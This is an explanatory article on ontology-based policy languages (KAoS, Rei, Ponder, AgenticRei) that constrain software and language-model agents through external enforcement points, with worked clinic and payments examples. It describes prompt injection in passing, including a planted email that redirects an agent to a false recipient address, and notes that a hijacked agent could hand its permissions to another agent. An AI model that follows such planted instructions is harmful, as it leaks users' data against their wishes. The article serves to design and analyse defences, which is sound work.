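# Ontology-based policies for constraining autonomous agents, and their practical limits

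## What an ontology-based policy is and where the idea came from

An ontology-based policy is a rule that constrains what a software agent does, using terms from a formal model of the agent's surroundings. An agent here is software that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. The formal model, or ontology, defines the classes of things in a domain, how they relate to one another, and which logical statements link them. The rule is stored outside the agent's code. A separate program checks each action the agent attempts against the rules in force, then allows or blocks it.

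Researchers developed the approach in the 1990s and early 2000s by applying methods for managing computer networks to the software agents of the day. It has come back in 2026 because of language-model agents, in which a large language model decides what to do and acts by calling tools that read files, send messages or change data. These agents can do a good deal of office work, but nobody can tell from reading an agent's code exactly what it will do next.

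### Why keep the rules outside the agent

Suppose a clinic lets an agent handle its correspondence and wants patient records to stay in the building. The clinic could put that rule inside the agent, as a line of code or, with a language-model agent, as an instruction in the prompt, the text the model reads before it starts work. *Semantic Web Languages for Policy Representation and Reasoning*, a 2003 comparison of three policy systems by Tonti, Bradshaw and colleagues, gives two reasons for putting the rule outside the agent. Administrators can then change the rule without changing source code, and the agent doesn't have to consent or cooperate.

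Being able to change rules matters because nobody can program an agent in advance for every situation it will meet. If the clinic starts working with a new laboratory on Tuesday, it wants new rules that day, without waiting for a new version of the agent. But moving a rule out of the code does not guarantee that it can be changed quickly. Ponder, one of the systems in the comparison, compiled each policy into a Java class, and its users could not alter the policy while the system was running. Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues report in *KAoS Policy Management for Semantic Web Services* (2004) that KAoS, another of the three, had a subtler problem when connected to Globus, a toolkit for sharing computers between institutions. The combined system granted access through short-lived certificates that nobody could revoke early, so a new rule took effect only after the old certificates ran out.

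Enforcement that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation matters because the agent may be buggy, badly designed or malicious, and a rule inside it is only as good as the code around it. Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, point out that a language model can also misread a rule in its prompt or follow only part of it. An attacker can also use prompt injection, which means planting text in an email or a web page to redirect a model that reads it. An outside check does not protect the model's reasoning from this, but it blocks the forbidden action when the hijacked agent attempts it. Joshi and colleagues compare the arrangement with an operating system, which cannot keep a user from falling for a malicious program but can limit what that program does once it runs.

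The claim that agents need not cooperate is sound for prohibitions, provided that the agent has no way around the check, but it is much weaker for duties. A program that intercepts email can withhold a message, but it cannot make a language model write a report. The system that Joshi and colleagues built registers a duty as soon as it arises and raises an alarm if the deadline passes, but the agent still has to perform the duty. KAoS either watches for the missing action and responds, or supplies extra software that helps to perform it.

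### Classes, instances and subsumption

The ontology supplies the terms that a rule outside the agent uses for the things it governs. A *class* is a kind of thing, such as a health record. An *instance* is one particular thing, such as file 4471, one patient's record. Relations connect instances, such as an email to its recipient or a record to its patient. People usually write ontologies in OWL, the Web Ontology Language, a standard that came out of the effort to give web pages a meaning that programs could process.

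Policies rely most on the relation called *subsumption*. Class B subsumes class A, written A ⊑ B, when every member of A must also be a member of B. This holds only when the statements in the ontology rule out any exception. Even if every file on the clinic's disk happened to be a health record, health record would not subsume file, because someone could save a staff rota tomorrow. If A ⊑ B and B ⊑ C, then A ⊑ C, and a program called a reasoner can draw that conclusion without anyone having written it down.

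OWL is based on *description logics*, a family of logics whose designers gave up some expressive power to keep questions of this sort decidable. A question is decidable if a program can always answer it, yes or no, in a finite number of steps. This is useful in a program that sits between an agent and a mail server, but the reduced expressive power means that some sensible rules can't be written. For example, Uszok and colleagues wanted to require that the results of a calculation go only to the parties who had supplied its data. The version of OWL they were using could not express this, because the rule ties one part of the action (who receives the results) to another (where the data came from).

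### A clinic's agent and its four kinds of rule

Give the clinic's agent three abilities: it can read records, send email and export files. Its ontology contains three statements, of which the two about records follow an example that Joshi and colleagues use:

- pediatric oncology record ⊑ health record
- health record ⊑ protected health information
- insurer ⊑ external party

Protected health information is a term from American law. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) summary of the federal privacy rule for health care, it covers information about a person's health, care or payment for care that identifies the person or could reasonably be used to do so. The law does not restrict the use of de-identified information. The statement about health records is therefore true only if "health record" means a record that identifies its patient. A research file without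 names or other identifiers belongs elsewhere in the ontology. If a modeller classified it as a health record, the agent would be blocked from doing something lawful.

Policy languages of this family have four kinds of rule. The clinic needs one of each.

| Kind of rule | What it means | The clinic's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The agent may do it | The agent may send protected health information to an insurer to obtain payment for care |
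| Prohibition | The agent must not do it | The agent must not send protected health information to an external party |
| Obligation | The agent must do it | After sending protected health information to an external party, the agent must enter the disclosure in a register |
| Dispensation | The agent need not do it after all | The agent need not register a disclosure made for payment |

These are simplified, but the law has the same structure. According to HHS, a health care provider may not disclose protected health information unless the privacy rule permits or requires it or the patient agrees in writing. The rule permits disclosure for payment, among other things. The clinic needs a register because patients have a right to an account of who has received their information over the previous six years. The provider may leave disclosures for payment out of that account.

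Suppose a clerk asks the agent to email file 4471, a child's chemotherapy notes, to an insurer in support of a claim. Before the email reaches the mail server, an *enforcement point*, the component that intercepts actions, holds it and sends a description of it to a *decision point*, the component that determines whether the action complies. (KAoS calls them an enforcer and a guard.) The description states who is sending what to whom, and for what purpose. The decision point then has to find the rules that apply. The prohibition doesn't mention oncology or insurers, but it applies because a pediatric oncology record is a health record, which is protected health information, and an insurer is an external party.

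The permission and the prohibition both apply to the email, so the clinic needs an order of *precedence*, which determines which rule wins when two disagree. If the permission ranks higher, the email goes out, and the dispensation cancels the duty to register it. If the prohibition ranks higher, the clinic cannot send its bills. If a drug company wanted the same file for marketing, only the prohibition would apply. The clinic also sets a *default rule*, either allow or deny, for actions that no rule covers, such as exporting next week's staff rota. Tonti and colleagues use "democracy" for a system that allows whatever no rule forbids, and "tyranny" for one that forbids whatever no rule allows.

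The purpose in that description deserves suspicion, because an email shows its sender and recipient but not its purpose. If the enforcement point asks the agent for the purpose, the permission depends on the agent's honesty, and the clinic again needs the agent's cooperation. The enforcement point would do better to look for a matching claim in the billing system, which the agent cannot write to.

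Joshi and colleagues contrast the ontology-based approach with Rego and Cedar, two languages in which companies now write access rules. An author using either one has to list every type of record that counts as protected, and a type that the clinic introduces later stays unprotected until someone notices. With an ontology, the author states the prohibition once, for the whole class. The advantage is real but slightly smaller than this contrast suggests. Where the default is to deny, an unlisted type of record is exposed only if some broader permission lets the agent reach it. Somebody must also still add the new type to the ontology in the right place, but that one addition brings it under every rule about health records, so the clinic doesn't have to update each rule separately.

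### From network management to language-model agents

The separation of rules from the machinery that enforces them comes from the people who ran large computer networks. In the 1990s they began to automate configuration, security and the sharing of capacity by writing rules that many devices would follow. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, eventually needed a glossary. *Terminology for Policy-Based Management* (Westerinen, Schnizlein and colleagues, 2001) defines a policy rule as the binding of a set of actions to a set of conditions, and it also defines the decision point and the enforcement point. In one of its examples, a network device receives a request to reserve capacity and queries a decision point elsewhere, which has to answer quickly to avoid delaying the connection. The clinic's email check works in the same way. The glossary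 also covers policies at different levels, from business goals down to the settings of a single device, and includes a warning that translation between levels may require information that the policy itself does not contain, which remains a difficulty today.

Ponder, from Imperial College London, was among the best-known languages of this period, and its developers pioneered many of the ideas that KAoS and Rei later used. A Ponder rule connects subjects with targets, which are particular software objects, and the actions are the operations those objects offer. A typical rule lets a certain professor read students' exercise files from seven in the morning to seven in the evening on weekdays. Because Ponder had no ontology, its tools had trouble with rules at different levels of generality. They could detect a conflict between two rules about the same file more easily than one between a rule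 about a file and a rule about a broad category that includes it.

KAoS began in the mid-1990s as a set of services for keeping software agents predictable and controllable. Its developers, at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition in Florida, were among the first to express policies in an ontology language, initially DAML and later its successor, OWL. By 2003 the core ontology had more than a hundred classes. Uszok and colleagues describe one of the test scenarios, in which a military coalition tries to rescue an airman from the Red Sea. The options include an American helicopter, a patrol boat and a helicopter from the fictional country of Gao, but coalition policy forbids using Gaoan helicopters for injured airmen. The scenario illustrates another reason to keep rules outside the components they govern, since Gao would be unlikely to write this rule into the description of its own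 helicopters, and its partners might prefer that Gao never learn of it.

Rei followed in 2002, in a technical report that Lalana Kagal wrote for HP Labs. Kagal and her colleagues designed it for pervasive computing, in which many devices and services meet and interact without a central administrator. Its rules look more like a logic program than like OWL. Its engine could only answer questions, so it could report that an agent had no right to do something but could not stop the agent. Tonti and colleagues count this as one of Rei's main drawbacks. Several of them built KAoS, which did have enforcers, so they were not neutral, but they were right on this point, because a program that only reports what is forbidden cannot protect a clinic's records.

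Industry has mostly adopted policy engines that don't use ontologies. Engines such as Cedar and Open Policy Agent (which uses Rego) allow or deny an action based on its listed attributes, without reasoning over classes, so their users don't have to do the specialist work of writing ontologies. When language-model agents arrived, suppliers such as Microsoft and Cisco built products on the premise that a fixed check should be applied outside the model, at the point of action. In April 2026 the US National Security Agency, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and several allied agencies recommended checking policy at every tool call, not just when the agent starts up.

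Joshi and colleagues take this as settling where to enforce rules. They object to the limits on what the rules can express, and propose AgenticRei, which revives Rei and adds the enforcement the original lacked. Three of the four authors, including Kagal, had published on Rei in 2003. They are particularly worried about "authority creep". They report that agents in financial firms start out as cautious pilots, and then staff gradually relax the confirmation steps and raise the spending thresholds until the agent has far more power than anyone decided to give it. If the threshold is part of a policy, raising it becomes a recorded change that somebody has to authorise.

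Their evidence consists of five worked policies and some timings, which show that the language can express the rules and that a computer can check them fast enough. Before relying on such a system, a clinic would also want to know how much unwanted behaviour the rules would catch, how much work they would require and how often they would block something the clinic wanted done. The agent might, for instance, type a child's diagnosis into the body of an email and attach nothing, so that the enforcement point detects no health record. The work includes building the ontology, writing the rules and keeping both up to date. As an example of a wrongly blocked action, a parent who asks for a child's record is usually entitled by law to receive it, but if the ontology classifies parents as external parties, the agent will be unable to send it.

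## Describing actions, actors and resources in an ontology

The clinic's prohibition refers to an agent, an act of sending, protected health information and an external party, and a decision point can apply it only if the ontology defines all four. KAoS first loads a core ontology that covers actions, actors, groups, places, the computing resources that actions involve, and the policies themselves. It then adds the ontologies that developers have written for a particular application. A clinic and a military coalition can therefore share the concept of a communication with a destination, while the clinic adds classes of records and the coalition adds classes of helicopters. In the system that Uszok and colleagues describe, individual agents and services enter the knowledge base last, when they register, sometimes while the system is already running. Administrators can then write rules about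 them.

### An action as a class

In KAoS, an action is a class with restrictions on its properties. Tonti and colleagues give the example of a university where professors may send final grades to their students over an encrypted channel once the director has approved. The action class for this policy is a subclass of "encrypted communication action" and restricts who performs the action, where it goes and who approved it. A separate policy statement permits this class and gives the permission a priority. Because the class is defined independently of the policy, an administrator can check whether one action class includes another before deciding which to allow.

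In the notation of description logic, the action that the clinic wants to forbid looks like this:

Disclosure ≡ SendEmail ⊓ ∃performedBy.ClinicAgent ⊓ ∃carries.ProtectedHealthInformation ⊓ ∃hasDestination.ExternalParty

The sign ⊓ means "and", and ∃carries.X means "carries at least one X". A disclosure is therefore any sending of an email that the clinic's agent performs, that carries at least one item of protected health information, and that has at least one external party among its destinations. The sign ≡ makes this a definition, so every disclosure has these four features and anything with all four is a disclosure. If the modeller wrote ⊑ instead, the reasoner could infer that a disclosure has the features, but it could never classify an email as a disclosure because it has them. Taken literally, one of the KAoS policies that Tonti and colleagues print has this defect.

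The OWL of the time could not express some ordinary rules. For example, the clinic wants its agent to send patients their own records, so the email's recipient must be the person the record is about. The rule about returning results to those who supplied the data posed the same problem. Uszok and colleagues worked around the gap by having KAoS first test whether the action fits the part of the class that OWL can express, and then compare the two values directly. This works for a single email, but comparing two classes that contain such conditions was still a research problem when they wrote. An administrator could therefore enforce the rule but could not fully analyse how it interacted with others.

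### One prohibition, many kinds of record

The main benefit of the ontology model is that a rule about a class applies to all its subclasses, which is why the clinic's prohibition covered a child's chemotherapy notes. Joshi and colleagues demonstrate this with a ban on reading protected health information. Their engine works out all the subclass links when it loads the ontology, so the ban also covers treatment plans and genetic test results, although the rule mentions neither.

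Joshi and colleagues overstate the contrast with Cedar. *Cedar* (2024), a paper on the language's design, describes a hierarchy in which any user, resource or action can have any number of parents. A clinic using Cedar could put its health records in one group and forbid the agent from sending anything in the group. But the application has to state each record's parents, whereas an OWL reasoner can deduce from the definition above that a particular email is a disclosure.

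Actions benefit from shared classes, as records do. A language-model agent may have separate tools for email, chat and shared folders, all from different suppliers. Xiong, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SecureGARD*, assign every tool call to a shared action class, so that a rule about sending covers each tool that sends. They tested the system on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions for the agent to find. Removing the shared classes cut the proportion of ordinary tasks the agent completed by 34 percentage points, presumably because a checker has to block any call whose effect it cannot identify.

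### When nobody adds the link

The rule applies only to declared subclasses. If the clinic starts storing genetic test results and nobody declares them a subclass of health record, the rule does not protect them, just as a rule that lists record types does not protect a type missing from the list.

A study of medical records shows how much damage such omissions can do. SNOMED CT is an international vocabulary of 370,014 clinical concepts, edited by experts and arranged by subclass links. Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, collected 407 links that experts had confirmed as missing, then searched the records of about seven million American patients with and without each link. One missing link was that osteoarthritis of the knee is a kind of arthritis of the knee. Without it, a search for patients with knee arthritis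 found 47,552 people instead of 660,907. The study concerned research queries, but a prohibition would collect the members of a class by following the same links. A rule forbidding a hospital's agent to disclose records of knee arthritis would therefore have missed 613,355 patients.

This was one of the worst cases. Another missing link, which should have put a type of breast cancer under inflammatory disorders of the breast, made its search miss only 34 of 60,272 patients. The loss is also smaller for broader classes, because a SNOMED CT concept can have several parents. When Hao and colleagues pooled the searches for knee arthritis and every class above it, the searches still found 97% of the patients they should have. The clinic would therefore do well to attach a prohibition to the broadest class for which it is correct, since a new type of record has more routes to a broad class than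 to a narrow one.

Wrong links between classes can make a prohibition too broad. SNOMED CT classified every finding about the content of a person's thought as a disturbance of thought content, so a search for such disturbances returned 212,681 patients, of whom only eight belonged in the results. A prohibition on that class would have blocked a great deal of lawful work.

Nobody knows how many links are missing, but 407 is surely a small part of them. In an earlier study, Hao and several of the same colleagues had a program flag 3,228 suspected omissions, and an expert confirmed 89 of 100 chosen at random. *Leveraging logical definitions and lexical features to detect missing IS-A relations* had 118 of 150 confirmed. A clinic's ontology would be far smaller and easier to check, but far fewer people would be checking it.

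A modeller can reduce the risk by defining a class by conditions instead of placing types under it by hand. American law defines protected health information this way, by what the information is about and whether it identifies someone, not by the type of document. J-PAL's *Protected Health Information (PHI)*, a guide for researchers, adds that an organisation subject to the privacy rule must have created the information or hold it. With these conditions in the ontology, a genetic test result would count as protected because it concerns an identifiable patient and the clinic holds it, even if nobody had thought about genetic tests. But a person or program must then supply those facts for every document, and may miss some.

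### How fine the classes should be

A class is worth having in an ontology if some rule treats its members differently and the enforcement point can recognise them. Uszok and colleagues needed only a general concept of communication with a given destination to keep a client off a chat service. They had to extend the ontology to control individual methods of a file-transfer service, because the core ontology had no matching actions. If a clinic's ontology contained only the action "use the mail system", the clinic could not let its agent read email while forbidding it to send any. If the ontology distinguished forty kinds of letter, the enforcement point would have to tell them apart. Tonti and colleagues warn that each action class needs its own enforcer, which is usually hard to write and requires programmers who understand both the class and the platform. They recommend designing an ontology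 like a database, around the questions people will ask most often.

Coarse descriptions of actions also make policy checks less conclusive. KAoS checks a plan in advance by comparing the planned class of action with the classes in its policies. If the planned class falls wholly within a forbidden class, KAoS can rule the plan out. If the classes only overlap, as they would for a plan to "email the file to someone", KAoS can determine only that the action might be forbidden.

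Records raise a separate difficulty because they have parts as well as kinds. SNOMED International's *Record Artifact*, a page of its editorial guide, describes a patient's computer record that contains reports, such as a cytology report, which in turn contain sections and section headers. The cytology report is a part of the patient's record rather than a kind of patient's record, so it should not be modelled as a subclass, and a rule about the whole record does not pass down to it. If an agent copies one paragraph of file 4471 into an email, the rule does not cover that paragraph. The clinic could state that every part of protected health information is itself protected, but this would also cover a header that reads "Results" and identifies nobody. Applying the legal definition at every level would be better, but the clinic would need a program that can recognise an identifying paragraph.

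### Using an ontology that someone else has built

Many fields already have an ontology, which saves the tedious work of writing hundreds of classes. Finance has FIBO, which is open source, available in OWL and updated quarterly, according to its maintainers' page, the EDM Council's *Financial Industry Business Ontology*. A bank whose systems use "client", "customer" and "counterparty" differently can map them all to FIBO's shared concepts. Joshi and colleagues recommend FIBO for production use, but they wrote a small ontology for their own payments policy. FIBO has transactions, amounts and parties, but no concept of an agent's action or of a limit on what the agent may do alone.

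A clinic would find a similar gap in SNOMED CT. SNOMED International's *Domain Specific Modeling* lists nineteen domains, from body structures to substances, and most describe patients and their treatment. One domain covers documents, but it is among the nine that have no concept model, which is the set of attributes editors use to define a concept. Without these attributes, a reasoner cannot deduce where a type of record belongs, so someone has to place it by hand. None of the domains deals with legal protection, so the clinic itself would have to write the most important statement, that health records are protected health information.

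Combining published ontologies brings a further risk, because their authors may disagree. Rovai (2026), in *From Certified Pairs to a Certified Hub*, linked a British government standard to thirteen other ontologies and used a reasoner to check the results. The Open Energy Ontology and the 2020 version of the Basic Formal Ontology contradicted each other before Rovai added any links. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction, so a decision point that used both could prove that any email was a forbidden disclosure and also that it was not. Rovai also linked the government standard to three building ontologies, and each pair passed its checks on its own. Merging all four left five classes that could not have any members, because two of the sources used "floor" in different senses.

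Links between ontologies can also introduce subclass relations that no author intended, which in a policy would extend a permission or prohibition to things nobody had considered. Rovai counted 526 such side effects in the unchecked links between pairs of ontologies. Human review alone left 73, while an automatic comparison of the class hierarchies removed them all. The clinic could check a few dozen classes of its own, linked to the parts of SNOMED CT that its rules use, more easily than a merger of several standards. It should still run the reasoner over the whole combination, since checking each pair was not enough for Rovai.

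### General statements and facts of the moment

An ontology used for policies combines general statements that should remain true over time, such as "Every insurer is an external party", with facts about individuals, such as "This email goes to an insurer". Logicians call the general statements the TBox and the facts about individuals the ABox. Xiong and colleagues freeze the TBox before the agent starts work and give each task a fresh ABox, which accepts only facts that the structured result of a tool call has confirmed.

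In one example of the benefit, a user asks an agent to send a payroll file to a colleague called Dora. An attacker has planted an email that gives a different address for her and claims that someone has already verified it. Under the TBox, sending requires a verified recipient. Text in an email cannot establish that a recipient is verified, so the system puts the action on hold and lets the agent look Dora up in the contacts. The address there doesn't match the one in the email, so the system blocks the original message.

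A modeller has to decide on which side of this line each piece of knowledge goes, and the choice can undo a policy. Joshi and colleagues want spending thresholds inside the policy, yet the payments policy they print contains no amount. It forbids the agent to execute a "high-value transaction" on its own, and the program that translates each payment into ontology terms supplies the label "high-value". Whoever maintains that program could raise the threshold without touching the policy. The current version of OWL allows a better arrangement, in which the number is part of the definition:

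HighValueTransaction ≡ Transaction ⊓ ∃amount.[≥ 10,000]

The translating program then reports only the amount, and the reasoner determines whether it is high. The clinic's programs can likewise report what they detect, such as an address or a file's origin, and leave the classification to the ontology.

### Unknown or false

Suppose a receptionist scans a handwritten note and saves it as file 5120, and the ontology records only that it is a file. Whether the note counts as protected health information then depends on how the system treats missing facts. OWL uses *open-world reasoning*, which treats a statement as unknown if it has been neither proved nor disproved. Most databases use *closed-world reasoning*, which treats any statement they can't establish as false, so the note would not count as protected health information.

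The clinic's prohibition does not stop the note in either case, because it applies only to an email that can be shown to contain protected health information. Joshi and colleagues mention support for the open-world assumption as an advantage over lists, but that support alone does not protect the note. Their engine draws its conclusions in advance, then checks each action against them. If it finds no match, the prohibition does not apply, just as if the note were known to be harmless. The note is blocked only because their system denies any action that no rule permits.

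The two kinds of reasoning give different results when a permission depends on something being absent. Suppose the clinic lets its agent send outsiders any file that is *not* protected health information. Under closed-world reasoning, the agent can send the note because nothing shows that it is protected, but under open-world reasoning it can't, because nobody can prove that the note is unprotected. Treating a missing fact as false is safe when the agent needs that fact to act, but dangerous when the fact would have stopped the agent. SecureGARD's treatment of Dora's address is an example of the safe case, though it causes some delay. The clinic can avoid the problem by wording the permission positively, so that the agent may send only files that a member of staff has marked as free of patient information.

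Open-world reasoning has a cost of its own, which appears as soon as a rule contains the word "all". The clinic might let its agent email anything to colleagues, and define such a message as follows:

InternalEmail ≡ SendEmail ⊓ ∀hasDestination.InternalParty

Here ∀ means that every destination is an internal party. If the agent addresses a message to Dr Ames and the front desk, both internal, the reasoner still cannot infer that the email is internal, because the facts do not rule out a third recipient. The facts must also state that every destination of this message is either Dr Ames or the front desk. An enforcement point that reads all the addresses, including blind copies, can add that statement. Stating that the message has at most two destinations would not be enough. OWL allows two names to refer to the same thing, so "Dr Ames" and "the front desk" might be one recipient, and the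 second could be external. The statement must also be true of the people who will read the message. If the front desk's address is a mailing list that includes an outside accountant, the reasoner will classify the email as internal and the accountant will receive it.

A statement about every item on a list is true when the list is empty. The policy for the university's grades that Tonti and colleagues print uses a construct that means "every approval comes from the director". If nobody has approved a message and the system treats the list of approvals as complete, the message satisfies this condition, and a professor could send out the grades without asking the director. To require an approval, the class also needs the condition ∃hasApproval.Director, which means that at least one approval from the director exists.

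## Writing permissions, prohibitions and duties

The clinic's Disclosure class covers certain emails but doesn't forbid them. To turn the class into a rule, an administrator has to specify the kind of rule, its rank among the other rules, and where a program will enforce it. KAoS and Rei combine these elements differently.

### The KAoS form

A KAoS policy is a short record that refers to an action class. For the clinic's prohibition, the record would have four entries:

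- Kind: negative authorization
- Controls: Disclosure
- Site of enforcement: the agent's side
- Priority: 10

In KAoS, a permission is a positive authorization, a prohibition is a negative authorization, a duty is a positive obligation, and a dispensation is a negative obligation.

Uszok, Bradshaw and colleagues explain in *Applying KAoS Services to Ensure Policy Compliance for Semantic Web Services Workflow* (2004) that a KAoS policy puts every condition into its action class, with no separate "if", and applies to any action that falls into that class. A duty also needs a trigger, the event or state that brings it into force. For the clinic's register, the trigger is sending a disclosure.

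When several policies apply to one action, KAoS sorts them by priority and applies the highest-ranking permission or prohibition. It collects duties only if the action is permitted, so a blocked email never creates a duty to register it.

The site of enforcement determines which emails a policy can catch. An enforcer beside the clinic's agent catches that agent's emails whichever mail server it uses. An enforcer at the mail server catches emails from every agent, including any installed without the administrator's knowledge, but misses anything sent by another route.

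Administrators normally write these policies in KPAT, a graphical editor that produces the underlying code and helps them avoid syntax errors. One example that Tonti and colleagues print in DAML, the forerunner of OWL, opens as a permission and closes as a prohibition. A computer would reject the file, but no one caught the mistake before the paper was published.

### The Rei form

Rei began as a set of statements in the style of Prolog, a programming language for logic. A rule gives somebody a right, a prohibition, an obligation or a dispensation over an action, under certain conditions. In Rei, "professors may examine students" looks like this:

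has(Var, right(examineStudent, professor(Var)))

*Var* is a variable that can stand for anyone. The rule gives Var the right to examine students if Var is a professor. A separate statement defines the action by its targets, preconditions and effects.

Rei also lets agents change one another's rights while the system is running. *Representing Security Policies in Web Information Systems* (García Clemente, Martínez Pérez and colleagues, 2005) lists six messages that do this: delegate, revoke, request, cancel, command and promise. A command creates a duty for its recipient, and a promise creates one for its sender. These messages suited pervasive computing, Rei's original setting. A clinic should grant the right to delegate sparingly, because an attacker who redirects the agent's language model could make the agent pass its permissions to another agent.

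The second version of Rei switched to OWL syntax but kept the variables. AgenticRei, the 2026 system by Joshi and colleagues, uses this version. A policy writer defines each condition as a named object with a subject, a property and a value, attaches the conditions to a permission or prohibition, and lists the resulting rules in a policy.

### One rule in three languages

Tonti and colleagues compared KAoS, Rei and Ponder by writing the same rule in each. The rule let professors send final grades to their own students, but only encrypted and only after the institute's director had approved. The researchers found the Ponder version easy to understand, the Rei version compact but hard to follow for anyone unused to logic programming, and the KAoS version very difficult to read without a tool like KPAT. They still preferred the ontology-based approach, mainly because a KAoS policy writer can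 describe any kind of encrypted communication in general terms. A Ponder policy writer has to know in advance that the system has an object called CommunicationChannel with a sending operation called "communication".

None of the three versions quite matches the English rule. The KAoS policy requires a professor, a student, encryption and the director's approval, but it has no condition about grades and covers every student in the institute, so a professor with the director's approval could send anything to anyone's students. A policy author could add the condition about grades in a line or two. Limiting the policy to a professor's own students is harder, because the condition depends on which professor is sending.

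The Rei and Ponder versions include both conditions, since each has a variable that stands for the professor. But both record the director's approval as a fact about the professor, while KAoS records it as a property of the message. As written, the Rei and Ponder versions would therefore let one approval cover every grade the professor ever sends. The Ponder version also compares the message's destination with the whole set of the professor's students so, taken literally, it would let a professor announce a grade to the entire class but not send it to only the student concerned.

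I take these slips seriously, even in illustrative code, because they are not harmless. Specialists made them while translating one sentence, and a clinic administrator would have to translate dozens.

The word "only" causes a different difficulty, because no permission can express it. If the system allows whatever no rule forbids, professors with permission to send encrypted grades can send unencrypted ones too, and the permission makes no difference. The restriction comes from the default rule. KAoS administrators set a default for each domain, which is a group of agents and resources they manage together. Ponder had no way to state a default, so the same policy could be strict on one installation and have no effect on another.

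### When one value depends on another

Suppose the clinic lets its agent send draft letters only to members of its own team. OWL has no variables, and a condition in an OWL class compares the values of one property with a fixed class. An author can therefore write "every recipient belongs to the billing team" but not "every recipient belongs to the sender's team". A clinic with three teams could write one class for each team and permit all three, but it would have to add a class whenever it formed a new team. An ontology is supposed to spare authors that kind of listing.

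KAoS filled this gap with *role-value maps*. In description logic a property is also called a role, and a role-value map compares the values that two chains of properties lead to. The team rule becomes:

OwnTeamEmail ≡ SendEmail ⊓ (hasDestination ⊆ performedBy ∘ memberOf ∘ hasMember)

The sign ∘ means "then follow". From an email, hasDestination leads to the set of its recipients. The other chain leads to the sender, then to the sender's team, then to everyone in that team. The sign ⊆ means that the first set must lie inside the second. If the agent's team consists of the agent, Dr Ames and Dr Brook, an email to the two doctors passes, but it fails if the agent adds an outside accountant.

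Authors can easily choose the wrong chains. It is tempting to compare teams with teams, and to require that every team a recipient belongs to is also one of the sender's:

hasDestination ∘ memberOf ⊆ performedBy ∘ memberOf

An accountant who belongs to no team would pass this test if the system treats its list of teams as complete, because the empty set is a subset of every set.

When a rule uses role-value maps, KAoS can enforce it on individual emails but can't fully analyse it. The maps come from an older system called KL-ONE, and in 1989 Manfred Schmidt-Schauss proved that subsumption in KL-ONE is undecidable. No program can determine in every case whether one class defined with these maps includes another, and KAoS relies on that comparison to find conflicts before rules take effect.

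Rei avoids the problem of expression because it has variables, but it has difficulty with analysis. *Rule-based and Ontology-based Policies*, by Toninelli, Bradshaw and colleagues, a team that included people from both projects, gives the example of Alice, a traveller waiting at an airport who wants to share music with others in the same place. In Rei, one variable stands for Alice's location, and the policy requires the other traveller's location to have the same value. Rei's engine can use conclusions drawn from an ontology as facts, but it can't apply the same reasoning to its own rules. Someone who wants to use the airport's printer therefore can't ask which policies govern printing, and has to send a document and see what happens.

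Toninelli and colleagues propose a hybrid, in which description logic classifies and compares policies while rules with variables enforce them. Such rules have a long history outside the ontology-based languages. Datalog, a simple logic language, consists of statements that one fact holds if certain others do, and a variable that appears twice must have the same value both times. Three of the twelve policy languages that De Coi and Olmedilla, in *A Review of Trust Management, Security and Privacy Policy Languages* (2008), compared were built on a version of Datalog. Rego was inspired by it too, according to Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language*, and handles the team rule without any extension:

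```
default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "send_email"
    some team in data.teams
    input.sender in team.members
    every recipient in input.recipients {
        recipient in team.members
    }
}
```

The first line sets the default to deny. The rule then allows an email if at least one team includes the sender and every recipient. For this kind of condition, a language that companies already use is more expressive than OWL.

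### Four requests through a payments policy

The most elaborate policy that Joshi and colleagues print governs an agent that makes payments for a financial firm. It contains four rules:

- A prohibition: the agent must not execute a high-value payment.
- A permission: the agent may execute a payment if it presents an approval from the treasury authority that the policy names.
- An obligation, attached to the permission: the agent must file a currency transaction report with FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit.
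- A dispensation: the agent need not file the report if the other party is exempt.

The permission takes priority over the prohibition, and the dispensation takes priority over the obligation. The policy denies any action that no rule permits. Suppose the firm counts payments of $10,000 or more as high-value.

| Request | Rules that match | Result as printed |
|---|---|---|
| $400, no approval | None | Denied by default |
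| $50,000, no approval | The prohibition | Forbidden |
| $50,000, approved | The prohibition and the permission, which ranks higher | Allowed, with a duty to report |
| $50,000, approved, to an exempt party | The same two, then the obligation and the dispensation, which ranks higher | Allowed, with no duty to report |

The last three results are intended, but the first is surely a mistake. Joshi and colleagues describe an agent that needs approval for high-value payments, which implies that it can make ordinary ones alone. But the only permission in the policy requires approval, so the agent can't pay a $400 stationery bill until a treasury officer approves it.

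If the officer does sign, the agent must report the stationery to FinCEN, because neither the permission nor the duty attached to it has a condition about the amount. Under American law, banks file these reports for cash transactions of more than $10,000.

To repair the policy, an author would first add a permission for ordinary payments. If that permission covered all payments, the author would have to rank it below the prohibition, or the agent could make large payments without approval. The reporting duty would also need its own conditions, and its fifteen-day deadline would have to be written into the rule, because the printed policy mentions it only in a comment.

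The exemption also has a gap. It tests whether something is an exempt person, but no property in the policy links a payment to its recipient. The program that prepares the request therefore has to supply the recipient for the test. If it supplied the payment instead, the exemption would never apply.

Removing the prohibition would not change which payments go through. A large payment without approval would still fail, because no permission covers it, and an approved one would still succeed. Four of the five policies in Joshi and colleagues' paper contain a prohibition, but none of these prohibitions affects whether an action goes ahead when its policy is taken on its own. One policy, for example, bans reading protected health information but doesn't permit the agent to read anything. The prohibition changes only the type of refusal the system records.

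When the default is to deny, a prohibition has an effect only if it overlaps with a permission that would otherwise apply. This happens mostly when several people write rules. One administrator at the clinic might permit the agent to send email while another forbids disclosures. Joshi and colleagues describe a good example, in which a company forbids exporting datasets, a project lets its members export one of them, and a regulatory rule permits an export in response to a subpoena. But the export policy they print omits the project's permission, leaving only a prohibition and a higher-ranking permission for agents with a credential from a named issuer. They say engines with flat lists of rules cannot express this policy, but a single Rego rule that checks the dataset's type and the credential's issuer would allow exactly the same exports.

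### Duties in other policy languages

Joshi and colleagues make their strongest claims for AgenticRei about duties. They write that XACML (an older XML standard for access rules), Rego and Cedar address only permissions and prohibitions. Later in the same paper they contradict this by acknowledging that XACML has obligations, but they object that these are instructions to the enforcement point which nobody tracks afterwards. According to De Coi and Olmedilla, an XACML policy can specify actions, which the engine collects while it evaluates a request and carries out before it replies. This would work for an entry in the clinic's register but not for a report due in fifteen days, so the objection has some force.

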